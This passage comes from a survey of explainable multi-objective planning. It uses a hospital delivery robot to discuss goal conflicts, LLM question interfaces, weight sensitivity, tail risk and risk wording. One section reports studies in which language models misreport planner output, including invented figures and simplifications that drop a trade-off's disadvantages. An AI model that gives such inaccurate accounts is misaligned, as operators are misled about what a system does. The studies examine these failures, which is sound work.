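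The search found the conflicts in 50 of the 90 Beluga problems, and a variant with a different heuristic found them in 55. The Pareto method solved only 10 with the first heuristic and 26 at best, because many policies were almost indistinguishable. On the problems that both methods solved with the same heuristic, the search averaged 42 seconds and the Pareto method 773. The Pareto method spends nearly all of this time before the first question and then answers almost instantly, so it might still suit an operator with many questions. The problems were small, with three to six components and two or three racks. The experiments measured only computation, so nobody has yet shown that operators understand conflicts between probabilities as well as conflicts between errands.

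### Asking in ordinary language

So far, the operator has had to express each question in a form the software accepts. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use language models to translate the operator's questions into that form. They first interviewed people at a manufacturing company who are due to work with an explainable planner, and identified six types of question. Two apply when the requirements are impossible to meet: "Why is there no plan?", which is answered with the conflicts, and "How can I get one?", which is answered with the corrections.

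The other four apply when a plan exists but misses something the user wants. Suppose the hospital requires only the 10-minute limit and the planner has chosen Middle:

| The operator asks | The software answers |
|---|---|
| Why isn't the collision risk within 2%? | That conflicts with the time limit. |
| What if I require it? | You would lose the time limit. |
| Can I require it? | No. |
| How can I get it? | Give up the time limit. |

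The first three answers describe the same conflict in different words. The answer to "Can I?" is just "no" because when the company's planners wrote sample answers to such questions, they never considered giving up a goal that the plan already met.

The language models don't look for conflicts themselves. Separate copies of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, handle the language, and a conventional solver handles the planning:

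1. A question translator identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. It can also answer simple questions directly, such as what the user may ask.
2. If the user mentions a new goal, a goal translator turns it into a logical formula. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes a rule that the children are never at the store.
3. The solver computes the conflicts and corrections.
4. An explanation translator puts the result into words, and may summarise it or select only part of it.

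Another copy suggests questions, because people in a pilot study struggled to think of any. Before answering a question, the chat shows how the software interpreted it, so the user can notice a mistake.

In the main study, 131 lay people worked on another parent's afternoon, this time with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. One group chatted with the language models, while the other picked from fixed questions and received answers from templates. Both groups had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of goals, which was worth 27 points.

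| | Language models | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average points | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The language models made no clear difference to the plans people found. People who used them rated the explanations as significantly more helpful and asked half as many questions. However, one question in the chat could cover many goals. Chat users asked 11.4 questions on average, which led to 41.7 requests to the solver, so they may have received more information than the other group. About 62% of their questions were suggestions they clicked on, so part of the benefit may come from the suggestions rather than from free conversation.

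In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat helps people who engage with it, but more motivated participants might both ask more questions and try harder.

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the software had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Some errors were unnecessary requests for clarification. In others, the software treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it to the explanation translator without consulting the solver. The researchers didn't measure whether the final wording was correct. They turned off the goal translator so that everyone had the same task.

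The planning problem had no probabilities either, and adding them would make translation harder. When a hospital operator types "get there within 10 minutes", the software has to translate this as either an average of at most 10 minutes or, say, a 95% chance of arriving within 10. Middle satisfies the first but might fail the second. Similarly, "at most a 2% risk" might apply to each delivery or to the average over a week, and only the second reading allows the coin flip.

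An incomplete translation into planner input could make compatible goals appear to conflict. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), three language models wrote valid planner input for all 20 variants of a construction problem and an agricultural one, but the planner failed on some of the construction variants because the problem definitions were incomplete. An operator who saw only "no plan exists" could blame the requirements when the fault was in the input.

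### Whether the words match the planner's output

A language model may also misreport a correct result. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a planner for a simulated moon rover. The rover must drill at three sites and reach its destination within 24 hours, although its speed is uncertain. Scientists can ask a language model about the plan, and the model can rerun the planner under new conditions or estimate the risk of finishing late, but it can't overrule the planner.

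The test used 115 questions. Faithfulness was the share of factual claims in an answer that the planner's data and the results of the model's tools supported. For GPT-5.4, it depended heavily on what the model had access to:

| What the model received | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| Instructions on vocabulary and sources as well | 56.1% |
| Planning tools as well | 72.6% |
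| Mission documents, source code and data as well | 90.9% |

Even in the best result, about one claim in eleven is unsupported. If these errors were independent, an answer with five claims would contain at least one about 38% of the time. The model made all the expected tool calls with the right settings for only 46.8% of the questions. It sometimes reached a correct answer another way, but an accurate report of the wrong calculation would also count as faithful.

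Some of the model's errors were about the planner's trade-offs. The rover's planner chooses possible drilling sites by a weighted sum of their expected scientific value and the uncertainty about that value. When the researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs the two, the model sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes described the planner as putting value first and using uncertainty only to break ties. A hospital operator who heard that the robot "puts safety first and uses time to break ties" would expect it to choose Long, and would misunderstand why it chose Middle. Ho and colleagues found that the unfaithful answers concerned planner behavior that the retrieved documents don't describe, so it would make sense to include the weights and the cost formula in those documents.

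Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, tended to invent details. When the researchers asked how much time the plan had to spare, it claimed that one stretch of the route contributed 1.4 hours, a figure that no tool had produced. Its overall score of 65.3% is unreliable because the judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with human labels only half the time, no better than chance. Opus judged GPT-5.4's answers and agreed with human labels 87.8% of the time, so GPT-5.4's score of 90.9% is more credible but still approximate.

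Operators may not notice such errors. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had language models explain the moves of a simulated rescue team. The explanations contained much less invented content when they were based on a decision tree that imitates the team's behaviour than when they were based on raw examples of it. The researchers asked 29 participants to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations, and found no significant link between the marks and the actual errors. They conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content. The study was too small to establish this, since its 95% interval for the odds ratio (about 0.3 to 10) includes both no ability and considerable ability, but it gives no reason to rely on operators to catch the errors.

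Shortening an explanation can also make it misleading. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a system that compares two robot plans using a formal model of the domain, then instructs a language model to make the comparison shorter and simpler without changing its meaning. Leaving out one disadvantage of a trade-off changes the meaning, even if every remaining sentence is true. The hospital could guard against this by showing the solver's result next to the language model's wording, with the conflicting limits and each route's minutes, risk and private rooms filled in directly from the planner.

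## Showing how the choice depends on the weights

A goal conflict exists whatever the planner's weights are, but the choice of the Middle route depends on them. The hospital weighted each minute at 1 and each collision at 100. To question these numbers, an operator needs to know what they mean and how much they would have to change before the robot took a different route.

### Why a weight doesn't measure importance

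Suppose a technician switches the robot's model from minutes to seconds but leaves the weights alone. Middle's total becomes 480 + 3 + 1 = 484. Direct's becomes 300 + 8 + 3 = 311, the lowest of the four, so the robot starts taking the riskiest route even though nobody has changed their mind about safety. To restore the old choice, the technician has to cut the weight on time to 1/60. Anyone who reads weights as importance would conclude that the hospital cares sixty times more about private rooms than about time.

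A weight therefore means nothing without its unit. An operator can disagree with "avoiding one collision is worth 100 minutes", but has no way to judge "collisions have a weight of 100". Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this a value trade-off, meaning how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another.

Some planners hide the units by rescaling every objective, for example so that the best available value counts as 0 and the worst as 1. The weights then depend on how widely the available policies differ:

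| Objective | Range across the four routes | Weight per unit | Weight of the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 to 12 minutes | 1 per minute | 7 |
| Collisions | 1% to 8% | 1 per percentage point | 7 |
| Private rooms | 0 to 3 | 1 per room | 3 |

A collision counts 100 times as much as a minute, but the full ranges of the two objectives count equally. Decision analysts call the figures in the last column swing weights because each gives the value of swinging an objective from its worst level to its best.

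Now suppose building work closes Direct. The robot wasn't using that route, so the closure shouldn't affect its choice. But the ranges shrink to 4 minutes, 2 percentage points and one room, so the swing weights should become 4, 2 and 1. If somebody keeps the old weights of 7, 7 and 3, Middle scores 0 + 7 + 3 = 10 and Long scores 7 + 0 + 0 = 7, and the robot switches to Long. On the new ranges, those weights make a collision worth 200 minutes.

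### How people set weights

People often make the same mistake. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes and found that participants adjusted their weights too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares such results on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. How much people adjust also depends on how they are asked. Monat lists these indices for the three methods Fischer (1995) tested: 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they judged swings, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they judged trade-offs.

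Monat gives an example in which this leads to a bad choice. A car buyer gives price 70% of the weight, and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Scaling these prices from 0 to 10 gives the cheapest car ten points for a saving of $200. It beats the most expensive car by 7 to 3, although the most expensive car is better on everything else. With full adjustment, price has only 18% of the weight and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swings, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

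Monat proposes taking the ends of each scale from the person's own experience instead of from the available options, so that people can keep the importance weights they are reluctant to change. Fischer objects that the options may then look almost identical. The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping its physical units and using swings only to ask questions.

For example, the operator could imagine a route with the worst value on everything (12 minutes, an 8% risk and three rooms) and say which improvement would matter most. Suppose they give 100 points to cutting the risk to 1%, 50 to cutting the time to 5 minutes and 20 to avoiding the rooms. Dividing by the ranges gives about 14 points for each percentage point of risk and 7 for each minute, so avoiding a collision is worth 200 minutes to this operator. Long is then equivalent to 14.0 minutes and Middle to 14.9, so the planner is choosing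 the wrong route for them.

An operator's answers still depend on how the questions are asked. Trade-off questions compare each objective with a reference objective. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about choosing an apartment and found that the choice of reference significantly biased the weights. Using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced the bias. In earlier experiments they review, swing questions produced weights that were too equal. An operator's stated weights are therefore only approximate, so it helps to know how large an error in them would change the route.

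### How far the weights can move

Let a collision cost $c$ minutes and keep a private room at one minute. The totals are:

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Direct | $8 + 0.08c$ |
| Middle | $9 + 0.03c$ |
| Detour | $11.5 + 0.02c$ |
| Long | $12 + 0.01c$ |

Middle costs less than Direct when $c$ is above 20, and less than Long when $c$ is below 150. Detour is never the cheapest. The software could tell the operator:

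> I chose Middle because the hospital values avoiding a collision at 100 minutes of delivery time. I would choose Middle for any value between 20 and 150 minutes, Direct below 20, and Long above 150.

This helps the operator tell which disagreements matter. An operator who thinks avoiding a collision is worth 60 minutes disagrees with the hospital's weight but would get the same route, while one who thinks it is worth 200 minutes has found a preference misalignment that changes what the robot should do. An operator with no figure in mind can compare the outcomes directly. At 300 deliveries a week, switching from Middle to Long would prevent about six collisions and 300 trips past a private room but add 20 hours of delivery time.

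The range from 20 to 150 assumes that the other weights are right. With a collision at 100 minutes, Middle stays the best route as long as a private room costs less than 2 minutes. But if a collision costs 140 minutes and a room 1.5, Long wins by 13.4 to 13.7, even though each figure is within its own range. If $r$ is the cost of a room in minutes, Middle beats Long only when

$$0.02c + r < 4.$$

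The range also depends on the model's estimates. If Middle's collision risk is really 4%, the upper limit falls from 150 minutes to 100, which is the weight the hospital uses. The wide range is therefore little reassurance to an operator who is unsure about both the risk and the weight.

Watching the robot won't reveal its weights, because it behaves identically at 30 minutes per collision and at 140. Similarly, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method for inferring preferences sometimes learned two distinct sets of preferences that led to the same policy. For systems that learn by trial and error, Mone and colleagues warn that even small changes in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining, so a range calculated from the old policies may no longer apply.

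### Solving the problem under many weightings

A large building has too many policies to compare their formulas directly, as we can with four. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023) instead run the planner with many combinations of weights and use statistics to summarise how the plans change.

They introduce the problem with a robot that can take either of two paths:

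| Path | Time | Collision cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through two non-public places | 3.41 | 1 | 3 |
| Around them | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With equal weights, the planner takes the path around the non-public places, even though it is slower and has the higher collision cost. The planner scores each objective as 1 minus the ratio of its cost to the worst cost. On this scale, the path through the non-public places scores 0.15 higher on time and 0.5 higher on collisions, but the path around them scores 1 higher on privacy. Equal weights therefore give the difference in privacy nearly seven times the influence of the difference in time. If collisions had no weight, time would need more than 87% of the weight before the planner took the quicker path.

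The full method has five steps:

1. Solve the MDP under a few hundred combinations of weights, spread evenly over the possibilities.
2. Record each solution as a row in a table, with its weights, its cost on each objective and its action wherever the robot has a choice. Remove columns that never vary.
3. Find the columns that account for most of the differences between rows, and group similar policies.
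4. Have an expert pick the columns worth a closer look.
5. Fit decision trees that predict an action or a cost from the weights or from other decisions.

Step 3 uses principal component analysis (PCA) for numbers. PCA finds the combinations of columns along which the rows differ most, and plots the columns using the first two. Columns that point in the same direction on the plot tend to rise together, and columns that point in opposite directions trade off. Multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) does the same for categories, such as which way the robot turns. The grouping method, $k$-means clustering, assigns each policy to the group with the nearest average.

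Wohlrab and colleagues applied this to a robot on a map with 69 locations, using 215 solutions:

| Technique | What a person can learn | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Which weights matter most, and which costs trade off | The privacy weight makes the most difference. Raising it leads to longer trips and more collisions |
| MCA | Which decisions go together | Robots that go from location 11 to 12 tend to continue to 18 |
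| Clustering | What general kinds of plan exist | Fast, balanced, collision-avoiding and privacy-protecting |
| Decision tree | Where a change in the weights changes a decision | From location 11, a high privacy weight with a low collision weight sends the robot to a public place, and more even weights send it to a private one |

The PCA result would be useful to an operator because it shows that the main trade-off on this map is between privacy and everything else. The plot also shows the three weights opposing each other, but this is because they add up to 1 in every sample, so raising one lowers the others whatever the map looks like. This opposition therefore doesn't support Wohlrab and colleagues' conclusion that people have to decide what to prioritise.

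Their second system is a fleet of drones that looks for targets while trying not to be shot down. Flying in tight formation with electronic countermeasures makes the drones safer but more likely to miss targets. In one situation, the decision tree shows that the fleet descends two levels if the weight on avoiding destruction is below 0.82, stays level if it is from 0.82 to 0.91, and climbs if it is higher. The three clusters contain 81.5%, 9.5% and 9% of the solutions, which nearly matches the widths of these intervals. A cluster's size therefore mostly reflects how many of the sampled weights lead to it, so an operator shouldn't take the largest cluster as the normal or recommended behaviour.

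The plots lose some information because they show only the first two dimensions. For the robot, these retain 75% of the variance with PCA and 78% with MCA. For the drones, they retain 65% and 56%, so the MCA plot of the drones' decisions omits 44% of the variance.

Wohlrab and colleagues compared the clusters with their own manual grouping and found good agreement, but they didn't test the explanations on users. They expect untrained people to find the plots difficult. They intend the method for training and for setting weights before deployment, not for continuous use while a system runs. In *Focusing on What Matters* (2024), Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues report on using similar techniques in software architecture, smart manufacturing and planning for service robots.

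*A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (Nilsson, 2023) presents a simpler tool for the same problem. Users change the weights and see the robot's best path on a map, with a text explanation. In interviews, people had named mathematics, lack of time and complexity as their main difficulties. Participants who thought aloud while using the tool rated it helpful, particularly with complexity, but these ratings don't show whether they could choose better weights.

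The software will never show Detour, whatever weightings it tries, because no weighted sum selects it. To discard redundant policies, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends keeping only those that are best under some setting of the preferences. When those preferences are weighted sums, this rule also removes Detour before the operator sees the list.

### Choosing from a set of policies

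An operator can also choose a policy without setting weights if the list of policies is short enough to compare. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) shortens the list by grouping policies by both their scores and their behaviour, since policies with similar scores can behave differently.

The method represents a policy's behaviour by running it 50 times and picking the five most critical states, where the choice of action matters most. It measures how far apart two policies are in their scores and in these states. A search algorithm then looks for ways to divide the policies into groups that are compact and well separated on both measures. It returns several groupings, some based more on scores and others more on behaviour, and the user picks the one that suits the decision.

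Osika and colleagues' main example is a simulated car on a motorway, with 12 policies. All 12 avoid collisions, so the remaining trade-off is between speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. Grouping the policies by score and grouping them by behaviour gave very different results, and agreement between the two was mostly close to chance. For instance, three fast policies had similar scores, but two overtook readily and the third always stayed far behind the car in front. The researchers suggest showing people without technical training one typical policy from each group.

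This would help an operator who has 80 policies to consider, but an operator who sees only one typical policy from a group can miss a better one in it. In a later paper with Mone, Osika and several of the same researchers called the method highly sensitive to its design choices. The researchers also interpreted the motorway groups themselves by watching videos, which an operator might find harder.

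### Learning preferences from targets and limits

Software can also learn a person's preferences from a series of choices. Usually the person picks the better of two options each time, and the software infers weights from the answers. This fails for an operator who prefers Detour to both Middle and Long, because no positive weights fit both answers. Software that assumes a weighted sum has to treat at least one of them as a mistake.

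Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, let people state targets and limits instead. A soft bound is a value the person would like to reach, and a hard bound is one the plan must not cross. In planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer, for example, a clinician might want to cover 95% of the tumour and refuse to go below 90%. Their system, Active-MoSH, works in rounds:

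1. The person sets a soft and a hard bound for each objective.
2. The software shows a few Pareto-optimal options.
3. The person moves one bound. The software takes this as a sign of interest in the options closest to the new bound.
4. The software updates its estimates of the person's weights and bounds, and shows new options.

An added component looks for overlooked alternatives. It relaxes a hard bound slightly and checks whether another objective could improve. If the hospital operator sets hard bounds of 11 minutes and 4% risk, only Middle and Detour remain. Relaxing the time limit to 12 minutes adds Long, so the operator learns that one more minute would allow a 1% risk and no private rooms.

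In the user study, 21 people on Mechanical Turk chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colours to meet a given editorial goal. They used Active-MoSH and three methods based on comparing or ranking images. By the second round, they had found better options with Active-MoSH than with pairwise comparison or full ranking (p = 0.05 for each), but not significantly better than with partial ranking (p = 0.07). They rated Active-MoSH 4.25 out of 5 for how well it let them express their preferences, and the other methods 2.58 to 3.58. Active-MoSH also required the most mental effort, at 3.75 against 2.25 to 3.00 for the other methods.

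The evidence that Active-MoSH increases confidence is mixed. Participants said they trusted it more. To measure confidence from behaviour, the researchers divided the round in which a good option first appeared by the total number of rounds, on the theory that confident people stop soon afterwards. On this measure, Active-MoSH wasn't significantly better at first. It beat the other methods after people had used it four times, but the users of those methods hadn't had the same practice. The measure is also odd, because people who stop one round after first seeing a good option score 0.9 if they saw it in round nine but only 0.5 if they saw it in round one.

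A domain expert also used the system to plan treatment for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes per case. The resulting plans scored 11% higher on average than the clinically approved ones, while plans found with the other methods scored about 20% lower. One plan covered more of the tumour than the approved plan and exposed the bladder to less radiation. This task is closer to an operator's work than choosing magazine covers, but only one expert took part.

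Even a good tool can influence the choice through its starting point. Sun and colleagues describe a production-scheduling experiment in which the starting point significantly affected the outcome of one interactive method, but not of another that let people explore freely. Similarly, an operator whose screen always opens on Middle may end up choosing a plan close to it.

### Should safety have a price?

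Many people find such trade-offs hard to make. Monat reports that participants in experiments by Beattie and Baron had significant difficulty, and that in five of the six experiments their weights didn't change with the range of outcomes. Beattie and Baron suspected that these fixed weights had a moral basis. In a study of pollution control, Stewart and Ely suggested that the weights people gave expressed general attitudes rather than specific trade-offs. An operator who rates safety 10 out of 10 may also be expressing a general attitude. Others simplify by ignoring criteria that matter, as firms often did in research cited by Bond and colleagues.

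One objection to the hospital's weights is that minutes shouldn't be compared with hurting a patient, because no number of them can make up for it. The usual reply is that the hospital makes this comparison whether or not it writes down a number. Only a parked robot has no risk, and anyone who uses a weighted sum that counts a room as one minute, and picks Middle over Long, values a collision at less than 150 minutes. But a manager who approved Middle because it seemed reasonable hasn't agreed that 149 minutes would be a fair exchange for a collision. The software should therefore present the implied figure as a consequence of the choice for the manager to check, not as something the manager believes.

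A hospital could set a limit on risk instead of weighting it against time. Limits involve trade-offs too, though they are harder to see. With a 2% limit and only minutes to minimise, the planner picks Detour. It won't add another minute and a half to halve the remaining risk, although it would have added any delay needed to get from 3% to 2%. That makes sense if risks above 2% are intolerable and those below it don't matter. Otherwise, the hospital can combine a limit with a weight, so that the planner still takes further reductions in risk into account.

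A fixed weight per minute also treats a hundred patients who each wait one minute the same as one patient who waits a hundred minutes for an urgent drug. Changing the weight won't fix this, so the hospital would need a separate objective, such as the number of urgent deliveries that arrive late.

The people who benefit from a trade-off may not be the ones it harms. Faster deliveries help the ward staff, while a collision may injure a visitor. Hayes and colleagues object that a weighted sum leaves the developer to decide between them. Showing everyone the range from 20 to 150 minutes at least gives them something specific to dispute. If they can't agree, software can offer several policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, by Kim and colleagues, computes a small set of policies for a range of ways to combine people's interests, from maximising the average to protecting whoever does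 worst. For each way, the set contains a nearly optimal policy. The hospital would still have to decide how much extra weight to give the worst-served ward.

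## Conveying probability and risk to people without training in statistics

Even when everyone agrees on the weights, the planner compares routes by their averages, while each ward waits for one particular delivery. The Middle route averages 8 minutes, but four runs in five take 6 minutes and one in five takes 16 because the robot has to wait for a lift.

Suppose the robot could also use a route called Steady, which always takes 8.5 minutes and matches Middle on collisions and private rooms. Middle dominates Steady because it is half a minute quicker on average and no worse on the other objectives, so the planner discards Steady and the operator never learns about it. But if a ward needs a drug within 10 minutes, Steady always arrives on time, while Middle is late on one run in five.

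### Measuring the bad runs

The simplest way to show the difference is to report the chance of missing the limit, which is 20% for Middle and zero for Steady. The planner can treat lateness as another objective, counting 1 for each delivery that takes more than 10 minutes, if the states in its model record elapsed time. Middle then no longer dominates Steady. Leaving lateness out, Middle's total is 12 and Steady's is 12.5, so the planner switches to Steady once avoiding a late delivery is worth more than 2.5 minutes.

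A limit treats a delivery that is one minute late the same as one that is an hour late. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also counts how late it is. It is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The slowest fifth of Middle's runs average 16 minutes. The slowest half contains all the 16-minute runs and some of the 6-minute ones, so it averages (0.2 × 16 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.5 = 10 minutes. For a share $\alpha$ of the runs and a delivery time $T$, the general formula is

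$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(T) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(T - z,\, 0)\big] \right),$$

where $z$ is a trial cut-off between ordinary runs and bad ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best cut-off for Middle is 6 minutes, and the formula gives 6 + 2 × (0.2 × 10) = 10 again.

| | Middle | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Chance of taking more than 10 minutes | 20% | 0% |
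| Average of the slowest half | 10 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Average of the slowest fifth | 16 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

Steady has the lower CVaR for any share of worst outcomes below 80%. Someone has to choose that share, and the choice is a preference, just as the choice of a weight is. Operators also shouldn't have to work out what the name means, especially since "95% CVaR" usually refers to the worst 5%. "The slowest one in five takes 16 minutes" gives the same information without the term.

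CVaR adds little for collisions because a run either has one or doesn't. The worst tenth of Middle's runs average 0.3 collisions each, which is just the 3% collision probability divided by 0.1.

### Valuing the average or averaging the value

A deadline makes the value of a delivery depend on its time in a way that no weight per minute can express. Let $u(T)$ be 1 if the drug arrives within 10 minutes and 0 if it doesn't. The hospital could apply $u$ to the average time or average $u$ over the runs:

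| | Value of the average, $u(\mathbb{E}[T])$ | Average of the value, $\mathbb{E}[u(T)]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 0.8 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 |

The first calculation rates the two routes as equally good, because 8 and 8.5 minutes are both within the limit. The second shows what happens to the patients. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, uses a power station to illustrate when each calculation is right. If the law limits the station's emissions over a year, the average matters, because a clean day can make up for a dirty one, but if the law limits emissions each day, every day has to comply. Hayes and colleagues draw the same distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one.

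The hospital probably needs both, because it cares about the total time the robot is busy over many runs, while a patient cares about a single run.

With a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. An operator who wants Steady therefore can't get it by changing the weights on minutes, collisions and rooms. Hayes shows in the thesis that when value comes from single runs and nobody has specified $u$, averages aren't enough to decide which policies to discard, and proposes keeping the full distribution of outcomes and comparing policies by methods such as stochastic dominance. In the simplest form of stochastic dominance, one route dominates another if it is at least as likely to meet every time limit and more likely to meet some. Middle is more likely to arrive within 7 minutes and Steady is more likely to arrive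 within 10, so neither dominates and the operator sees both.

### Forty deliveries a day

A small risk per delivery adds up. If each delivery has a collision risk of $p$ and the deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 40 deliveries is $1 - (1-p)^{40}$.

| Route | Risk per run | Chance of at least one collision a day | Average collisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1% | 33% | 0.4 |
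| Middle | 3% | 70% | 1.2 |
| Direct | 8% | 96% | 3.2 |

An operator who approved Middle because 3% sounded negligible may be surprised that most days will have a collision. Over longer periods, though, the chance of at least one collision stops being useful for comparing routes. In a week of 280 deliveries, it is 94% for Long and over 99.9% for Middle, so the routes look nearly the same even though Middle causes three times as many collisions. The average number of collisions shows the difference clearly, at about three a week for Long and eight for Middle.

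The daily figures also assume that collisions are independent. Suppose the passage beyond the lifts is crowded all day on one day in four, and Middle's risk is 9% on those days and 1% on the others. The average is still 1.2 collisions a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day falls from 70% to about 49% because the collisions cluster on the crowded days. The operator would then do better to find out whether the passage is crowded that day.

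### Percentages, counts and words

Most experiments on wording a probability come from medicine. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles published up to 2020 in which patients and other lay people saw the same probability in different forms. People seem to judge "3%" and "3 in 100" as equally large. Five findings showed no significant difference, and a sixth that did came from a comparison in which the layout also changed.

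Writing the same risk as "1 in 33" tends to make it seem larger. Sixteen findings in the review showed this effect and six didn't. In a later experiment, *From numerical to empathy*, the 1-in-X form led people to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The form also makes risks harder to compare, because 1 in 100 is a smaller risk than 1 in 33 even though 100 is the larger number.

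These studies measured how large a probability seemed, not whether people understood it. The evidence on understanding is thinner. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) covered recall, comparison and calculation in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, and rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient. They found that neither percentages nor counts were consistently better when people had to find or remember a figure.

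Words are riskier than either. The European Commission defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, so Middle's collisions would be common. Twelve high-quality findings in the review show that people take the Commission's terms to mean something more likely, or more worrying, than the official numbers. Experts don't necessarily agree on what such words mean either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports what people in Scotland took "likely" to mean. When they answered with a frequency, 54% of the forecasts' users and 53% of the forecasters put it at 50% or less. When other users answered with a percentage chance, only 18% did. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) recommends always giving the numerical range next to the word. If a robot has already computed the number,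 there seems to be little reason to include the word.

### Combining two probabilities

Counts have a clearer advantage when people have to combine probabilities. Suppose a sensor at the lifts warns of crowding on 80% of the runs when the passage is crowded and on 20% of the runs when it is clear, and the passage is crowded on a quarter of all runs. If the sensor gives a warning, how likely is it that the passage is crowded? The tempting answer is 80%. Counting out 100 runs gives a different one:

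- On 25 runs the passage is crowded, and the sensor warns on 20 of them.
- On 75 runs it is clear, and the sensor warns on 15 of them.

So 20 of the 35 warnings, or 57%, are correct. Ancker and colleagues reserve the term "natural frequencies" for linked counts like these, but other writers use it for any statement of the form "3 in 100". This difference in usage probably explains some of the conflicting advice. For example, *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes natural frequencies as consistently easier than percentages, but the review doesn't support that claim for a single probability.

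Most people get the wrong answer even with linked counts. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* gave medical and psychology students problems of this kind about medical tests. They answered correctly 36.2% of the time with natural frequencies and 21.6% of the time with odds and likelihood ratios, which express how much a test result should change an estimate. The gap was smaller among students who hadn't seen such problems before. An operator doesn't need to do this calculation, because the software can report the 57%.

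### Very small risks

Suppose one collision in a thousand injures somebody. Middle's risk of an injury is then 3 in 100,000 deliveries and Long's is 1 in 100,000. Few people have an intuitive sense of risks this small, and a picture of 100 deliveries can't show them.

*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* recommends counts out of 100 even for low values, but "0.003 in 100 deliveries" is hard to picture. Using 100,000 as the denominator for both routes at least makes them easy to compare. The hospital can also express the risk as time. At 280 deliveries a week, Middle would injure someone about once in two years and Long about once in seven. But in one study in Ancker and colleagues' review, adding a very long interval (one case in 3,500 years) made a threat seem smaller.

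Another option is a scale on which each step is ten times the last, with familiar risks marked for comparison. Compared with a 1-in-X figure, such scales made a health risk seem larger in all three findings on perceived size and more worrying in both findings on concern. The familiar risks, rather than the scale itself, may cause this effect.

### Gains, losses and proportions

The robot could say that Middle hits something on 3 deliveries in 100, or that it completes 97 in 100 without a collision. Ancker and colleagues compared eight findings on bad events. In four, the event seemed more likely when people were told the chance of it happening, and the other four showed no effect. In all eleven findings on good events, success seemed more likely when people were told the chance of success.

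Framing can change choices too. In a well-known problem, people choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, more people take the gamble. Giving the numbers for both outcomes, 3 and 97 in 100, is an easy precaution, although the evidence doesn't show that it removes the effect.

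The same reduction in collision risk can be stated in relative terms ("Long cuts the risk by two-thirds") or absolute terms ("Long cuts the risk from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100"). Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, report that relative differences have more influence on how effective something seems and on what people intend to do, while people calculate more accurately with absolute figures. An operator who has to weigh two percentage points of risk against four minutes needs the absolute figures.

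The order in which benefits and risks are presented may also matter. In one high-quality study, people who read about a drug's benefits first thought its side effects more likely and worried about them more. Sukkerd and colleagues' contrast sentences always give an alternative's gain before its loss. If the same effect occurs with these sentences, this order makes the alternatives look slightly worse than they are and favours the plan the robot has already chosen.

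### Pictures and animations

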